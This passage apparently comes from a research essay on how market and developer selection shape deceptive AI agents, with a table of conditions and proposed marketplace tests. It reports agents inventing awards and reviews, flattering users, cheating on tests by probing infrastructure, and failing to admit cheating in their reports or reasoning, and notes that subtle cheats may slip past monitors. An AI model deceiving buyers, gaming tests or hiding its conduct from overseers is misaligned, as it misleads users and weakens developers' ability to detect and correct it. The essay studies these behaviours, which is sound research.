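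None of these texts adapted to the buyer, so the sellers' agents didn't need to model anyone's beliefs. Adding a fixed sentence takes almost no effort, so deception has little downside for sellers as long as some buyers believe the sentence and the rest don't punish it. As owners replace weaker buying agents, the same sentence should earn sellers less.

The table combines this evidence with results from earlier sections. It gives separate predictions for depth and deception because the same condition can push them in different directions.

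| Condition | Predicted effect on depth | Predicted effect on deception | Evidence that the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off contact | Favours a first step when situations vary; repeated contact can reward a second | More, because victims can't retaliate later | Agents in the simulated market didn't learn from past deals; agents on social platforms may meet again |
| Hidden types | More in pure competition; if types are partly visible, short-sighted cooperators can survive, as in Heller's model | More, because deceivers can pass as cooperators | Users in Project Deal didn't notice which model served them less well |
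| Cheap new identities | Less, because a liar can change its name instead of predicting who will check | More | A name and a description were enough to register in the simulated market |
| Unverifiable claims | Little effect; claims that only some clients check reward modelling the client | More, and copied claims are enough | The simulated market let sellers invent awards and reviews |
| Many naive counterparts | Little reward for going beyond one step | More, mostly simple lies | Weaker models fell for fixed tricks; stronger ones mostly didn't |
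| Cheap computation | More if the game rewards depth, unless the fastest offer wins | Unclear, because both tailoring lies and checking them become cheaper | Benchmark prices fell about 13-fold a year |

These conditions can also offset one another. Cheap computation makes a second step of reasoning practical for sellers, but a buyer that accepts the first offer gives them a reason not to reason that far.

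### People as targets

Many agents deal with people, who can't upgrade themselves the way owners can upgrade a model. Hammond and colleagues note that people's preferences can reinforce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Selecting agents by ratings could therefore favour flattery, which need not take much reasoning. Selecting them by the money they raise would favour persuasiveness, though persuasion doesn't require lying.

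An agent can argue openly or hide that it is trying to persuade. If arguing openly changed more minds, people who selected agents for their ability to change opinions would favour those that argue openly, and long-term schemes would be unlikely to spread.

False claims could still spread in that case, because people who know an agent is trying to persuade them may believe a made-up statistic anyway. El and Zou's models spread more disinformation as they learned to win the approval of simulated audiences.

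### Developers who select against deception

Developers also select against deception. Boudry argues that AI companies retrain models they catch deceiving, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on one form of deception. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test, so training may already be working. If it is, market rewards for cheating may not matter much, because users will be choosing among models that rarely cheat.

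This pressure affects only behavior that developers can detect. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't reliably admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. The models also often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning. AISI used another model to search the records for cheating, but warns that such methods may become less effective as models improve.

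Imperfect detection can change which kind of cheating survives. Suppose there are 50 crude and 50 subtle cheating variants, and a developer catches and removes 90% of the crude ones and 30% of the subtle ones. That leaves 5 crude and 35 subtle variants. The number of cheating variants falls by 60%, but the subtle share rises from 50% to 88%. This would favour deeper strategic reasoning only if the subtle variants escaped because they modelled the checker, since a variant that escaped by luck would survive just as well.

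Kouremetis saw a similar shift when telling models not to cheat. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Eight models still passed some tests by cheating, and the instructions sometimes increased cheating in four models. This wasn't selection, because the models were responding to a prompt, but it shows that pressure against one method of cheating can lead to another.

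Removing a cheat doesn't undo its influence on agents that have already seen it. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat.

Developers also don't control everything that gets copied. A supplier writes its own agent's prompt and keeps the profit when the agent makes a false promise, regardless of who trained the model. The supplier can also switch to an open-weight model and retrain it. A platform under federated governance could expel that supplier, but no one has that authority in an open environment.

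### Predictions that marketplace records could test

Simple claims that nobody can check should spread before elaborate schemes, because agents can copy them without planning. Marketplace records would then show many sellers using the same false phrases with every buyer well before lies tailored to individual buyers became common. Tailored lies could also come first, because language models can plan a lie without prior selection for deception. In that case, the deception would more likely come from the agents' own reasoning than from copying.

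If a platform began to verify one kind of claim, such as awards, false claims should shift to kinds it still couldn't verify, such as delivery times. This shift should be faster if agents plan their lies than if they only copy them.

A platform could also require a deposit from a random half of its new sellers. Those sellers should make fewer false claims, and the false claims they still make should depend more on who is listening, because a seller with something to lose has a reason to predict who will check. If the deposit reduced all kinds of false claims equally, there would be little reason to think that reputation selects for depth.

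Finally, a platform could hold all offers until a deadline, so that answering first gives no advantage. If the pressure to answer quickly keeps sellers' reasoning shallow, sellers should start paying for more reasoning, and those that model their rivals should win more often. If neither happened, the more likely explanation would be that an extra step of reasoning isn't worth much in these markets.
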